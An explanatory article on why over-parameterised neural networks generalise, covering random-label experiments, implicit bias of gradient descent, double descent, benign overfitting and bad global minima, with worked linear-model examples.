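# Why a better-optimised solution can generalise better than the one training selects in over-parameterised networks

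## The puzzle, and three ways a solution can be better optimised

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, combines it with the weights in a series of simple steps, and returns an output, such as the name of the object in the photograph. Training starts with random weights. It then measures the network's error on a set of examples with known answers and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, repeating this many thousands of times. The usual method, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), calculates each adjustment from a small random batch of examples instead of the whole set.

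The average error on those examples is the training loss. Whoever trains the network already has the answers to those examples, and lowers the training loss only as a means to getting good answers for new inputs. Performance on new inputs is called generalisation. It is usually estimated by the held-out loss, which is the average error on examples used neither for training nor for choosing settings. Held-out examples must not be used to choose settings because, as the textbook *Deep Learning with Python* warns, each time a developer adjusts a network after looking at its score on some examples, a little information about those examples leaks into the design. After enough rounds, the score overstates performance on new inputs. Even a clean held-out set gives only an estimate of the error over all possible inputs, and *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the literature sometimes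 blurs the two.

### Why more optimisation ought to make things worse

The standard worry about training is overfitting. Any set of examples contains regularities, but also accidents, such as a mislabelled photograph or a rare word that appears only in one hostile film review. Early in training, the network picks up regularities, and the training loss and held-out loss fall together. Later it starts to fit the accidents, and the training loss keeps falling while the held-out loss levels off and then rises. *Deep Learning with Python* warns about fitting a model to its training data: "If you do that too well, overfitting kicks in ..." *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018) quotes an older statistics textbook that goes further and treats any model with zero training error as overfit.

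Many networks are over-parameterised, meaning that they have more weights than training examples and usually enough to fit those examples exactly. People routinely train such networks to zero or nearly zero training loss, and the results often predict new data well. In some cases, a setting of the weights that achieves a lower value of the quantity training tries to minimise also does better on new data than the setting at which ordinary training ends. That should not happen if fitting too well is the problem, because past a certain point a better score on the training data would then mean a worse score on new data, and a stronger optimiser would only make the result worse.

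Comparing the number of weights with the number of examples is a rough test of over-parameterisation. Belkin and colleagues point out that a network with several outputs needs about as many weights as the number of examples multiplied by the number of outputs. For ImageNet, which has about a million photographs in a thousand categories, that is roughly a billion weights, more than many networks built for it have. Wilson (2025) notes in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that large language models often fail the test too.

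Where a network does pass, the examples no longer determine the weights. An exact fit imposes one equation per example (for a single output), and with more weights than equations there are infinitely many solutions. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (E, Ma and colleagues, 2020) cites a result that the exact fits form a surface whose dimension is the number of weights minus the number of examples. A network with a million weights and 50,000 examples would have 950,000 independent directions in which its weights could move without changing the fit. Each point on that surface is an interpolating solution. The point on or near the surface where a training run ends is its selected solution, which depends on the details of the training procedure as well as on the data.

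### The random-label experiments

Theorists had known for years that large networks generalise better than their size suggests they should; *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the observation back to 1996. An experiment by Zhang, Bengio and colleagues in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) made the puzzle pressing. They took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and replaced every label with one drawn at random, so one picture of a frog might be labelled "truck" and another "ship". The labels then had no connection to the images, and a network could score well on the training images only by memorising the label of each one.

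They then trained four standard networks on the scrambled data: small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are built for images, and two plain fully connected networks. They kept the learning rate and schedule used for the real data and switched off the usual methods for preventing overfitting.

| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
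|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

Guessing among ten classes gives 10% accuracy, so the networks in the right-hand column learned nothing useful, yet they fitted the training set almost perfectly. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. The networks also fitted images whose pixels Zhang and colleagues had shuffled, and images of random noise. When only a fraction of the labels were randomised, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with that fraction towards the 90% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, a larger Inception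 network that had not been tuned for random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on about 1.28 million randomly labelled training photographs and 0.11% on the test set.

Fitting random labels takes less capacity than it seems to. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer and 2*n* + *d* weights can match any *n* target values on inputs of *d* numbers each. For their cropped CIFAR-10 images, that is 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of what the small Inception has. The labels also contain little information relative to the network's size. A random label out of ten carries about 3.3 bits, so 50,000 of them carry about 166,000 bits, or a tenth of a bit per Inception weight. Later measurements of transformers, the networks behind language models, found much higher storage capacities. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) reports 3.5 to 3.6 bits per weight on sequences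 of random symbols, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 on random labels. The architectures and data differ, so the comparison is loose, but the margin is wide.

The experiment rules out explanations in which these networks generalised on real images because they could not memorise, as they would then have failed on random labels. Training accuracy alone also cannot distinguish a useful network from a useless one, because the small Inception scored 100% with both real and random labels.

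The fact that a network can fit random labels does not show that it memorises true ones, though people sometimes read the result that way. Wilson makes this point and disputes that the result called for a rethink. A Gaussian process, a much older statistical method, also fits every label in a partly scrambled CIFAR-10 and still predicts respectably. On Wilson's account, this behaviour requires only a flexible model that prefers simple solutions among those that fit. Such a model uses a simple solution when the data allow one and a complicated one when the data are noise. This account seems right but incomplete. It shifts the question from what a network can fit to which fit it ends up with, and why.

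### Better on what measure?

Two solutions can change places depending on what one measures, so "better optimised" is an incomplete phrase. Training procedures often minimise something other than the training loss. The commonest addition is weight decay, a pull of the weights towards zero during training, closely related to a penalty on their squared size. The quantity that the procedure is set to minimise, training loss plus any penalty, is the training objective:

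training objective = training loss + λ × (sum of the squared weights)

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With λ at zero the objective and the training loss are the same thing.

Suppose a network has two possible settings of its weights. The memorising solution stores each training example separately, which takes large weights and fits the training data perfectly. The rule-following solution applies a general rule, which takes much smaller weights but gets a few odd examples slightly wrong. Let λ be 0.001.

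| | Memorising solution | Rule-following solution |
|---|---|---|
| Training loss | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Squared size of weights | 100 | 20 |
| Penalty | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Training objective | 0.10 | 0.03 |

The memorising solution has the lower training loss and the rule-following solution has the lower objective value, so "the better-optimised solution" could refer to either. The ranking by objective value also depends on λ. The two values are equal when 100λ = 0.01 + 20λ, that is, at λ = 0.000125, and with any weaker penalty the memorising solution is lower on both measures.

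The table doesn't guarantee that the rule-following solution has a lower held-out loss, because the rule might be an accident of the sample. Small weights don't guarantee it either, because the same function can have weights of different sizes. For example, suppose a network in effect multiplies together two weights in successive layers. In the common type of network that passes positive signals through unchanged, the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) give identical outputs. They therefore have the same held-out loss, even though their squared weights sum to 2 and 100.01 and so incur different penalties.

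Theory can offer a ceiling. Wilson restates an old result for a loss between 0 and 1: with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of *n* training examples,

expected loss on new data ≤ training loss + √[ (log(1/P) + log(1/δ)) / 2*n* ]

where P is the share of belief that the analyst assigned to the solution before seeing the data. Giving more belief to solutions with shorter descriptions is one way to assign it. With 50,000 examples and δ at 0.05, a solution that takes 10,000 bits to describe gets a ceiling about 0.26 above its training loss, and one that takes 100,000 bits a ceiling about 0.83 above. If the rule-following solution has the shorter description, its ceiling is lower. But a lower ceiling is not a lower loss, and the two solutions could still come out in the opposite order beneath it.

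### Three causes

Suppose we find another setting of the network's weights that has a lower held-out loss than the solution training selected. We can distinguish three possible causes of this difference by comparing the two solutions on the training objective.

If the alternative has a better value of the training objective than the solution training selected, there is an optimisation shortfall. In the invented example, this would mean that training with λ at 0.001 ended at the memorising solution, with an objective of 0.10, when 0.03 was attainable. More steps, a different step size or a stronger optimiser could in principle fix this. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) reports a real case in which gradient descent on the full data set at every step reached 32.71% test accuracy, against 85.52% for SGD with batches of 32, and did not fit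 the training data well either. The paper attributes this to the lack of randomness in full-batch training. That explanation is doubtful in general, since Wilson cites work in which full-batch descent did nearly as well as SGD on large residual networks. A step size or step count that suited only the small batches would produce the same failure.

If the two solutions tie on the objective, lowering it further can't separate them, and the difference comes from the procedure's implicit bias, which is its tendency to reach some tied solutions rather than others. This bias is known exactly in certain linear models, where gradient descent from zero ends at the minimum-norm solution, the exact fit with the smallest weights. The invented pair would be a case of this kind if we removed the penalty and supposed that the rule-following solution also fits perfectly, so that both score 0.00.

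Solutions that fit the training data equally well can perform very differently on new data. In *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations*, Huang, Emam and colleagues (2019) trained one network twice on photographs of house numbers, with the same initial weights and settings. The first run was ordinary, while the second added a term to the loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both runs ended with 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was 97.1% for the first and 28.2% for the second. The experiment shows that a network can fit its training data exactly and still generalise badly, but it gives little evidence of how often this happens in ordinary training, because the bad solution was reached by deliberately rewarding wrong answers.

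Smaller differences appear without sabotage. In the same batch-size experiments from 2026, runs with batches of 32 and of 2,048 both reached 100% training accuracy but differed by 2.25 percentage points on the test set. This is decent evidence of implicit bias, though the two runs may have had different training losses. The usual training loss depends on how confident the answers are as well as whether they are right, so it can keep falling after accuracy reaches 100%.

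Some of the generalisation attributed to the "implicit bias" of the training procedure may come from the network itself. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) analyses a procedure that draws weights uniformly at random from all the bounded settings that fit the data to within a small tolerance. The procedure could not be run in practice, but it generalises if some much smaller network could explain the data. A small network can be embedded in a large one in an enormous number of ways, so the fits that generalise take up far more volume than those that don't. Suppose the small network has width *w* and depth *d*, the large one has width *W* and depth *D*, and there are *n* training examples. With high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random draw misses the tolerance is at most of the order of *wdWD*/*n*, up to logarithmic factors. The large network has about *W*²*D* weights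 so, ignoring constants, the bound can be informative for an over-parameterised network only if *W* exceeds *wd*. For example, with *w* = 5, *d* = 2, *W* = 100 and *D* = 5, *wdWD* is 5,000 and the large network has about 50,000 weights, so 20,000 examples would be enough for the bound but still fewer than the weights. The neglected constants could easily make the bound uninformative at that size, so the theorem is better evidence for the mechanism than for any particular number.

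The remaining possibility is that the alternative does better on new data but worse on the objective. If the solution with the best attainable objective is not the one with the best held-out loss, the cause is objective mismatch. The invented pair is an example if λ is zero and the rule-following solution does generalise better, because perfect optimisation would select the solution with an objective of 0.00 over the rule-following one, at 0.01. A stronger optimiser would only reach the solution that generalises worse more reliably, so the remedy is to change the objective.

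Diffusion models, which learn to generate images by removing noise from noisy copies of their training images, are the clearest real example of models that would generalise worse if they minimised their training loss exactly. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2025) explains that the function that exactly minimises the usual loss is a weighted average of the training images, and a model that computes it can generate only those images. Diffusion models are useful only because training or limited size keeps them from reaching this optimum.

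Other cases are harder to classify. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) compares SGD with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. Adam drove the training loss practically to zero and had a test loss of 0.220, while SGD stopped at a training loss of about 0.064 and had a test loss of 0.060. Adam's better-optimised solution had more than three times the test loss, which looks like mismatch. But some other zero-loss solution might do as well as the one SGD found, in which case the problem would be which exact fit Adam reached. The step sizes were also not tuned to make the optimisers comparable.

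The causes can occur together, and sometimes one hides another. Early stopping deliberately leaves the training objective less well optimised, which helps when that objective is mismatched. *Generalization in Deep Learning*, a chapter of Dive into Deep Learning, calls early stopping crucial when labels are noisy and reports little benefit when they are clean and the classes separable. Zhang and colleagues saw both patterns. Early stopping gave no gain on CIFAR-10, but on ImageNet without other regularisation, test accuracy peaked at 63.16% during training and ended at 59.80%. They chose the stopping point using the test set, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller. Diagnosing a real case therefore requires comparing the two solutions on more than one measure, starting with the training objective.

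### A small gap is not a low loss

Papers on this subject often report the generalisation gap, which is the held-out loss minus the training loss. The vocabulary is a trap. Zhang and colleagues use "generalization error" for the gap, while E and colleagues use the same phrase for the error on new data itself. The two quantities obey a simple identity:

held-out loss = training loss + generalisation gap

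Held-out loss is the training loss plus the generalisation gap, so a small gap alone doesn't make it low. An untrained network that guesses among ten classes is wrong about 90% of the time on both the training and held-out sets, so its gap is close to zero even though it is useless. In *Do Highly Over-Parameterized Neural Networks Generalize Since Bad Solutions Are Rare?*, Martinetz and Martinetz (2023) correctly state that a small training error gives a good solution when the gap is small.

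Less extreme cases do more harm because they look like progress. Suppose one solution has a training loss of 0.00 and a gap of 0.08, and a heavily penalised one has a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.01. The penalty has cut the gap by seven eighths but raised the held-out loss from 0.08 to 0.11. The CIFAR-10 results of Zhang and colleagues include a small example. In the fully connected network with one hidden layer, weight decay narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy from 49.49 to 49.41 points, while test accuracy fell from 50.51% to 50.39%. That drop is twelve of the 10,000 test images, which is noise, but the arithmetic is the same for larger differences.

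Interpolating solutions have zero training loss, so their generalisation gap equals their held-out loss, and ranking them by either gives the same order. The two measures can give different rankings when one of the solutions does not fit the training data exactly, as with the rule-following solution, whose training loss is 0.01.

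## How training chooses among exact fits in a linear model

Calculating which interpolating solution a training procedure will reach is hard for a neural network but takes only a few lines of algebra for a linear model, which predicts with a weighted sum of its inputs.

### Why gradient descent ends at the smallest weights

Suppose there are *n* training examples and *p* weights, with *p* larger than *n*. Write xᵢ for the input of example *i*, yᵢ for its label and w for the list of weights. The prediction w·xᵢ multiplies each weight by the matching input number and adds up the results. Gradient descent on half the total squared error repeats one update:

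w ← w + s × [ (y₁ − w·x₁) x₁ + … + (yₙ − w·xₙ) xₙ ]

where s is the step size. Each term in the bracket is a training input multiplied by the current error on that example. If the weights start at zero, then after every step they are a sum of multiples of the training inputs. Mathematicians call the set of all such sums the span of the inputs. Training never moves the weights out of it, because a move at right angles to every training input changes no training prediction, and so the loss has no slope in that direction.

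Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, give a step size that guarantees convergence: at most 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of XᵀX, where X is the matrix whose rows are the training inputs. If an exact fit exists, the weights then converge to one. Call it ŵ. Any other exact fit has the form ŵ + z, where z·xᵢ = 0 for every example, because both fits make the same training predictions. Since ŵ is a sum of multiples of the inputs, ŵ·z = 0 too, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

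‖ŵ + z‖² = ‖ŵ‖² + ‖z‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. Every other exact fit is therefore larger, and ŵ is the minimum-norm solution.

The same argument applies to SGD if it converges to an exact fit, because each SGD step is also a sum of multiples of training inputs. If training starts somewhere other than zero, it ends at the exact fit closest to the starting point. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, also proves that adding a weight-decay penalty of λ × ‖w‖² to the squared error and then shrinking λ towards zero leads to the same ŵ that gradient descent from zero reaches without a penalty.

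### Two examples and three weights

Let the training inputs be (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1), let both labels be 1, and let the true weights be (0, 0, 1), so that the label is simply the third input number. An exact fit needs w₁ + w₃ = 1 and w₂ + w₃ = 1. If the third weight is t, the other two must both be 1 − t, so the exact fits are

(1 − t, 1 − t, t)

for any value of t. The truth is the one with t = 1.

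Gradient descent starts with all three weights at zero and an error of 1 on both examples. The first step moves the weights to s × (1, 1, 2), where s is the step size and (1, 1, 2) is the sum of the two inputs. The two errors stay equal after each step, so the weights keep the form (c, c, 2c). Each prediction is 3c, which matches the label when c = 1/3. With a step size of 0.1, c goes from 0 to 0.1, 0.17 and then 0.219, covering 30% of the remaining distance at every step. Training ends at (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). This is the exact fit with the smallest sum of squared weights, because an exact fit whose third weight is t has a sum of 2(1 − t)² + t², which is lowest at t = 2/3.

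Suppose each input number in new data is drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The cross terms then average to zero, so the expected squared error is the sum of the squared differences between the model's weights and the true ones. For the exact fit at t, this is 3(1 − t)², so the solution found by gradient descent has an expected squared error of 1/3.

Choosing the fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights does better. That sum is 2|1 − t| + |t|, which equals 2 − t between 0 and 1 and 3t − 2 above 1. It is lowest at t = 1, so this rule recovers the true solution and has no error. Both solutions have zero training loss, so the difference in their error comes only from implicit bias.

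Now suppose the true weights are (1/3, 1/3, 2/3). The labels are still 1/3 + 2/3 = 1, so the training data are unchanged and every procedure gives the same answer as before. But the ranking reverses, because gradient descent now finds the true weights exactly, while the rule that minimises absolute weights has an expected squared error of 1/3. In general, if the truth is at t\*, the exact fit at t has an error of 3(t − t\*)². A rule that uses only the training data must give the same t for both problems. It could choose t = 5/6, with an error of 1/12 in each, but it can't be best in both. No selection rule is therefore best for every problem, and a rule's success depends on how well the solutions it favours match the true weights.

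| Exact fit | Sum of squared weights | Sum of absolute weights | Largest weight | Error if truth is (0, 0, 1) | Error if truth is (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3, 2/3) | 2/3 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) | 3/4 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/12 |

Fairly small changes to training can change which of these rows it reaches. Zhao replaces each weight by the square of a new number and runs gradient descent on the new numbers, which leaves the loss unchanged as a function of the original weights. Each weight then moves at a speed proportional to its current size, so weights near zero barely move while larger ones move quickly. From a small positive start and with very small steps, this procedure typically ends near the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute weights among those with no negative weights. In the example, starting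 every weight at 0.0001 leads to about (0.01, 0.01, 0.99). The third weight ends up largest because it contributes to both predictions and so grows at twice the relative rate of the others.

The third row comes from changing the optimiser. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (Barzilai and Shamir, 2026) notes that Adam and methods that use only the sign of each slope are known, in various regimes, to reach the exact fit whose largest weight is as small as possible. In the example, a sign-based method moves all three weights by equal amounts and stops at (1/2, 1/2, 1/2) if its steps shrink suitably.

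### Double descent

Real labels contain errors, unlike the labels considered so far, and an exact fit has to reproduce those errors. How much this harms generalisation depends strongly on how many weights the model has.

Belkin and colleagues trained a two-layer network on 10,000 images of handwritten digits. They fixed the first layer's weights at random values, so training the second layer was a linear regression on *N* random features. When several exact fits existed, they chose the one with the smallest norm. As *N* grew, test error fell, then rose to a peak at *N* = 10,000, where the model had just enough features to fit the training data exactly and was useless for classification. Beyond that point, test error fell again and ended below its earlier minimum. They named this pattern double descent.

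A small case shows what causes the peak. Suppose the true weights are all zero and the only training example has a label of 1, so the label is pure noise. If the model has one feature, with a value of 0.1 on that example, an exact fit needs a weight of 10, and the expected squared error on standard normal inputs is 100. If we add a second feature with a value of 1, the minimum-norm fit is about (0.10, 0.99), and the error drops to 0.99. When there are as many weights as examples, there is usually only one exact fit, even if it needs very large weights to fit the noise. Adding weights makes other exact fits possible, including ones that fit the same noise with smaller weights.

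Hastie and colleagues calculated the whole curve for inputs whose numbers are independent with mean 0 and variance 1. Let γ be *p*/*n*, let r² be the sum of the squared true weights, and let σ² be the variance of the label noise. When *n* and *p* are large, the expected squared error, beyond the noise that no model could predict, approaches

σ² × γ/(1 − γ) when γ < 1

r² × (1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) when γ > 1

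The noise terms grow without limit as γ approaches 1 from either side. Past the peak, the noise term shrinks but the other term grows, because the minimum-norm solution lies in the span of the *n* inputs, which covers a smaller part of the weight space as *p* grows. On average, the solution misses a share 1 − *n*/*p* of the true weights' squared norm. With two examples, three weights and r² = 1, the average amount missed is 1/3, which happens to equal the error in the worked example.

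The second descent therefore need not reach a low error. In this setting, Hastie and colleagues find that the lowest error always occurs with fewer weights than examples. Over-parameterisation gives the lowest error when additional weights add information. In one of their models, every feature is a noisy view of the same few hidden factors. The error past the peak then keeps falling as features are added, and it is lowest in the limit of extreme over-parameterisation.

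### Why a well-tuned penalty removes the peak

Ridge regression is linear regression that minimises the total squared error plus a penalty of λ × ‖w‖². *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues, 2020) proves that with the best λ and independent standard normal inputs, more training examples never increase the expected error. The best λ is pσ²/r² for any number of examples.

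Their proof also explains the peak. We can split the error into contributions from *p* directions, each with a number g (a singular value of X) that measures how much the training inputs vary along it. Without a penalty, a direction with g above zero contributes σ²/g², which is enormous when g is close to zero. Such directions appear when *n* is close to *p*. With the best penalty, the contribution is

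σ² / (g² + λ)

which can't exceed σ²/λ, or r²/*p*. All *p* contributions together therefore can't exceed r², the error from predicting zero every time. Adding an example never reduces any of the ordered values of g, so the total can only fall or stay the same.

The table applies these formulas, in their large-size limit, to a model with 1,000 weights, r² = 4 and σ² = 1, for which the best λ is 250. It also includes the best possible exact fit, which someone who knew the true weights could pick out. *Harmless interpolation of noisy data in regression* (Muthukumar, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2019) derives its error. To fit the data exactly, a model's weights must differ from the true weights by an amount that reproduces the noise, and the best exact fit makes this difference as small as possible. For these inputs, its error is the noise term in the formula for γ > 1.

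| Training examples | Minimum-norm or least-squares fit | Best possible exact fit | Best squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.71 | 0.11 | 3.69 |
| 500 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.56 |
| 900 | 9.40 | 9.00 | 1.72 |
| 1,100 | 10.00 | none exists | 1.42 |
| 2,000 | 1.00 | none exists | 0.70 |

Without a penalty, going from 500 examples to 900 triples the error. With the best penalty, the error falls in every row.

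The table also shows two of the causes of poor generalisation. With 900 examples, the cause is objective mismatch. Every exact fit minimises the squared error on the training examples, yet even the best of them has about five times the error of the penalised solution, which does not fit exactly, so no change in implicit bias could close the gap. With 100 examples, the penalty barely helps, but another exact fit would cut the error from 3.71 to 0.11. The main problem there is which exact fit training selects, although finding the better one requires some knowledge of the truth that a squared penalty does not provide.

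The penalty has to be strong enough to reduce the peak at *n* = *p*. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, in simulations with 512 weights, a penalty setting of 0.00001 left a large peak, while 0.1 greatly reduced it. The guarantee also doesn't hold for all data. Nakkiran and colleagues construct a two-weight problem, with much noisier labels for one kind of input than for the other, in which the best achievable error rises from under 8.157 with one example to over 8.179 with two. For normal inputs with unequal variances or correlations, they only conjecture that the error never rises, with numerical support. In the hidden-factor model of Hastie and colleagues, the best λ goes to zero when over-parameterisation is large, so an exact fit is as good as any penalised one.

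### When fitting noise exactly is harmless

Muthukumar and colleagues show that when there are many more weights (*p*) than examples (*n*), noise adds roughly σ² × *n*/*p* to the test error of even the best possible exact fit. If the number of weights stays at twice or ten times the number of examples, collecting more data doesn't reduce this added error. It vanishes only if the number of weights grows faster than the number of examples.

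Their explanation uses aliases, an engineering term for features that are indistinguishable on the training inputs but unrelated on new ones. Suppose that fitting some noise takes a coefficient of c and that *m* aliases could each supply it. The sum of squared coefficients is smallest when each alias takes c/*m*. Because the aliases are unrelated on new inputs, their squared errors there add up to *m* × (c/*m*)² = c²/*m*. The noise therefore does less harm when there are more aliases.

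The minimum-norm solution does the same to real signal. If the true weight on one of those features is 1, the solution gives that feature only 1/*m* and spreads the rest over the others, which Muthukumar and colleagues call signal bleed. This happens in the table with 100 examples, where the noise does almost no harm but most of the signal is lost too.

Unequal variances can solve this problem, because the minimum-norm solution then divides a coefficient among aliases in proportion to their variances. If one feature has a variance of 1 and its 999 aliases each have a variance of 0.0001, the first feature gets 1/1.0999, or 91%, of the coefficient. The aliases share the remaining 9% so thinly that it does little harm. The solution therefore preserves most of a signal carried by the high-variance feature, but it also preserves noise that falls on that feature, so such features must be few compared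 with the number of examples.

Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, turn this into exact conditions for the minimum-norm solution. Order the variances of the inputs along their principal directions from largest to smallest, v₁, v₂ and so on, scaled so that v₁ = 1. For any *k*, define two measures of the directions after the first *k*:

r_k = (sum of the remaining variances) / (largest remaining variance)

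R_k = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares)

Both equal the number of remaining directions when their variances are all the same, and both are smaller when a few directions dominate. Let *k*\* be the smallest *k* for which r_k is at least a certain constant times *n*. The noise then costs σ² × (*k*\*/*n* + *n*/R_k\*), up to constant factors. Fitting it exactly is harmless, or "benign", if three quantities approach zero as *n* grows:

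- r₀/*n*, so that the signal does not bleed away;
- *k*\*/*n*, so that few directions preserve the noise;
- *n*/R_k\*, so that the remaining directions are numerous enough to dilute it.

With 1,000 examples, ten directions of variance 1 and a million of variance 0.00001, the variances add up to 20, so r₀/*n* is 0.02. The other two quantities are 0.01 and 0.001, so the noise adds little error. If all million directions had a variance of 1, the noise would still add little error, but r₀/*n* would be about 1,000 and the signal would be lost. If each direction instead had half the variance of the one before, r_k would be 2 for every *k*, so no *k*\* would exist, and the noise would add at least a fixed fraction of σ² to the error, however many examples there were.

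These conditions assume that the inputs are linear combinations of independent components without heavy tails, and that the true relationship is linear. *The Implicit Bias of Benign Overfitting* (2022) shows that when the true relationship is not linear, the minimum-norm solution generally fails to approach the best linear predictor, even if the variances are ideal by the usual conditions.

The choice of exact fit also matters, and noise can reverse the result of the three-weight example. Minimising the sum of absolute weights is good at finding a signal that depends on few features, but it also fits the noise using only about as many features as there are examples. Muthukumar and colleagues find that the resulting error hardly falls as weights are added. Barzilai and Shamir prove that when inputs are randomly +1 or −1, suitably scaled, this error can even grow in proportion to the logarithm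 of *n*. Earlier results favouring this method relied on normally distributed inputs.

Muthukumar and colleagues therefore combine the two rules. They first use a sparse method to find the signal, then fit what is left over with the minimum-norm solution. When the true weights are sparse, the result is an exact fit whose test error is within a constant factor of the best possible.

An exact fit to noisy data can be harmless without being helpful. Muthukumar and colleagues point out that ridge regression is itself a minimum-norm exact fit in a larger model, which has one extra feature for each training example. Each extra feature is non-zero only on its own example, so it can absorb noise in training without affecting predictions on new data. Real features can dilute noise, but they can't keep it out of those predictions entirely.

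Bartlett and colleagues caution that their theorem does not apply directly to deep networks. Even very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models during training, do not satisfy the theorem's assumption about independent components.

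## Why networks with the same training loss can differ on new data

Nobody has a general formula for which exact fit to the training data an ordinary neural network will reach. Researchers therefore often construct exact fits that do badly on new data, then ask why ordinary training seldom ends at one. One of the two explanations that have had the most attention is that solutions that do well on new data fill far more of the weight space than those that do badly. The other is that training favours flat solutions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the loss.

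### Bad exact fits are close at hand

Huang and colleagues produced their bad house-number network by minimising a modified loss:

(1 − β) × (average of −log p over the training images) + β × (average of −log(1 − p) over the extra images)

Here p is the probability that the network assigns to the correct label, and β is the share of extra images in each batch. The first average is the usual training loss. The second is lowest when the network assigns zero probability to the correct label. A large enough network can reduce both to zero.

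The same method shows that such solutions can lie close to the path of ordinary training. Huang and colleagues trained a network with SGD on a toy problem with two classes of points, and started the modified training from the weights after every tenth pass through the data. Each time, it found a nearby solution with almost perfect training accuracy but a test accuracy below 53%, where guessing would give 50%. The ordinary run ended with a test accuracy of 98.5%.

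That method needs extra labelled examples for the network to get wrong, but Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) needed only the training images in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*. They made copies of each image, blanked out some of the pixels, gave every copy a random label and trained a network until it had memorised the labels. Starting from those weights, they then used plain SGD to train the network on the original images with the true labels. On CIFAR-10, ResNet18, a standard image network, reached 100% training accuracy from either these weights or ordinary random ones. Its test accuracy was 84.8% from the random weights and 56.0% from the weights that had memorised random labels. They saw the same pattern with four networks on four image collections, with test accuracy falling by as much as 40 percentage points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

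The distance the weights moved helps to explain this. ResNet18's weights moved by about 95% of their final size during training from an ordinary start, but by only 21% from the random-label start. Plain SGD changed the random-label network just enough to fit the true labels and left most of the memorised structure in place. In a linear model, gradient descent ends at the exact fit closest to where it started, and something similar seems to happen here.

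Liu and colleagues then added the usual training aids, separately and together. Training accuracy was at least 99.99% in every row of the table.

| Added to plain SGD | Test accuracy from random weights | Test accuracy from random-label weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Random crops and flips of the images | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
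| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Liu and colleagues take this as evidence that explicit regularisation, meaning penalties and altered training images, matters more than people had thought. Weight decay and altered images fit that reading because both change the training objective, and so can favour one exact fit over another. Momentum fits it less well, because it adds a share of each past step to the next one without changing the objective, yet by itself it almost closed the gap. At their setting of 0.9, steps in a constant direction build up to ten times their normal length, so momentum may have helped by making the steps larger. Liu and colleagues kept the step sizes fixed across the comparison and acknowledge that unusually large ones might also let plain SGD recover from a bad start.

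With all three aids, the weights moved from the random-label start by 12.4 times their final size, which Liu and colleagues describe as travelling far from the bad solution. The weights could move that far only if they started at least 11.4 times as large as they ended. Much of the movement was therefore shrinkage, and very little of the memorising network can have remained.

### Do good solutions take up more room?

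Nobody starts training from memorised random labels in practice, so these experiments leave open why an ordinary start works so well. Huang and colleagues tested whether the choice of optimiser was responsible. They trained one image network on CIFAR-10 with eleven gradient-based methods and two others. All thirteen did far better on the test set than a linear model with 298,369 weights, which also fitted the training data perfectly but scored only 49% on the test set. They conclude that the shape of the loss, more than the optimiser, leads training to good solutions. However, results differed between optimisers, and the linear model's score is easy to beat.

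They explain the difference by the volume of the basin around each solution, which is the region where the loss stays below a cutoff they set at 0.1. A partly random search is more likely to end in a large basin than in a small one. To estimate a basin's volume, they moved away from the solution in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the loss passed the cutoff. For a network with N weights, the volume is proportional to the average of r^N. On the house-number data, they estimated that the basins around good solutions were at least 10^10,000 times as large as those around bad ones.

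Such figures arise because small differences in width compound across many dimensions. In a network with 270,000 weights, about the size of one that Huang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a basin that is 9% wider in every direction has more than 10^10,000 times the volume.

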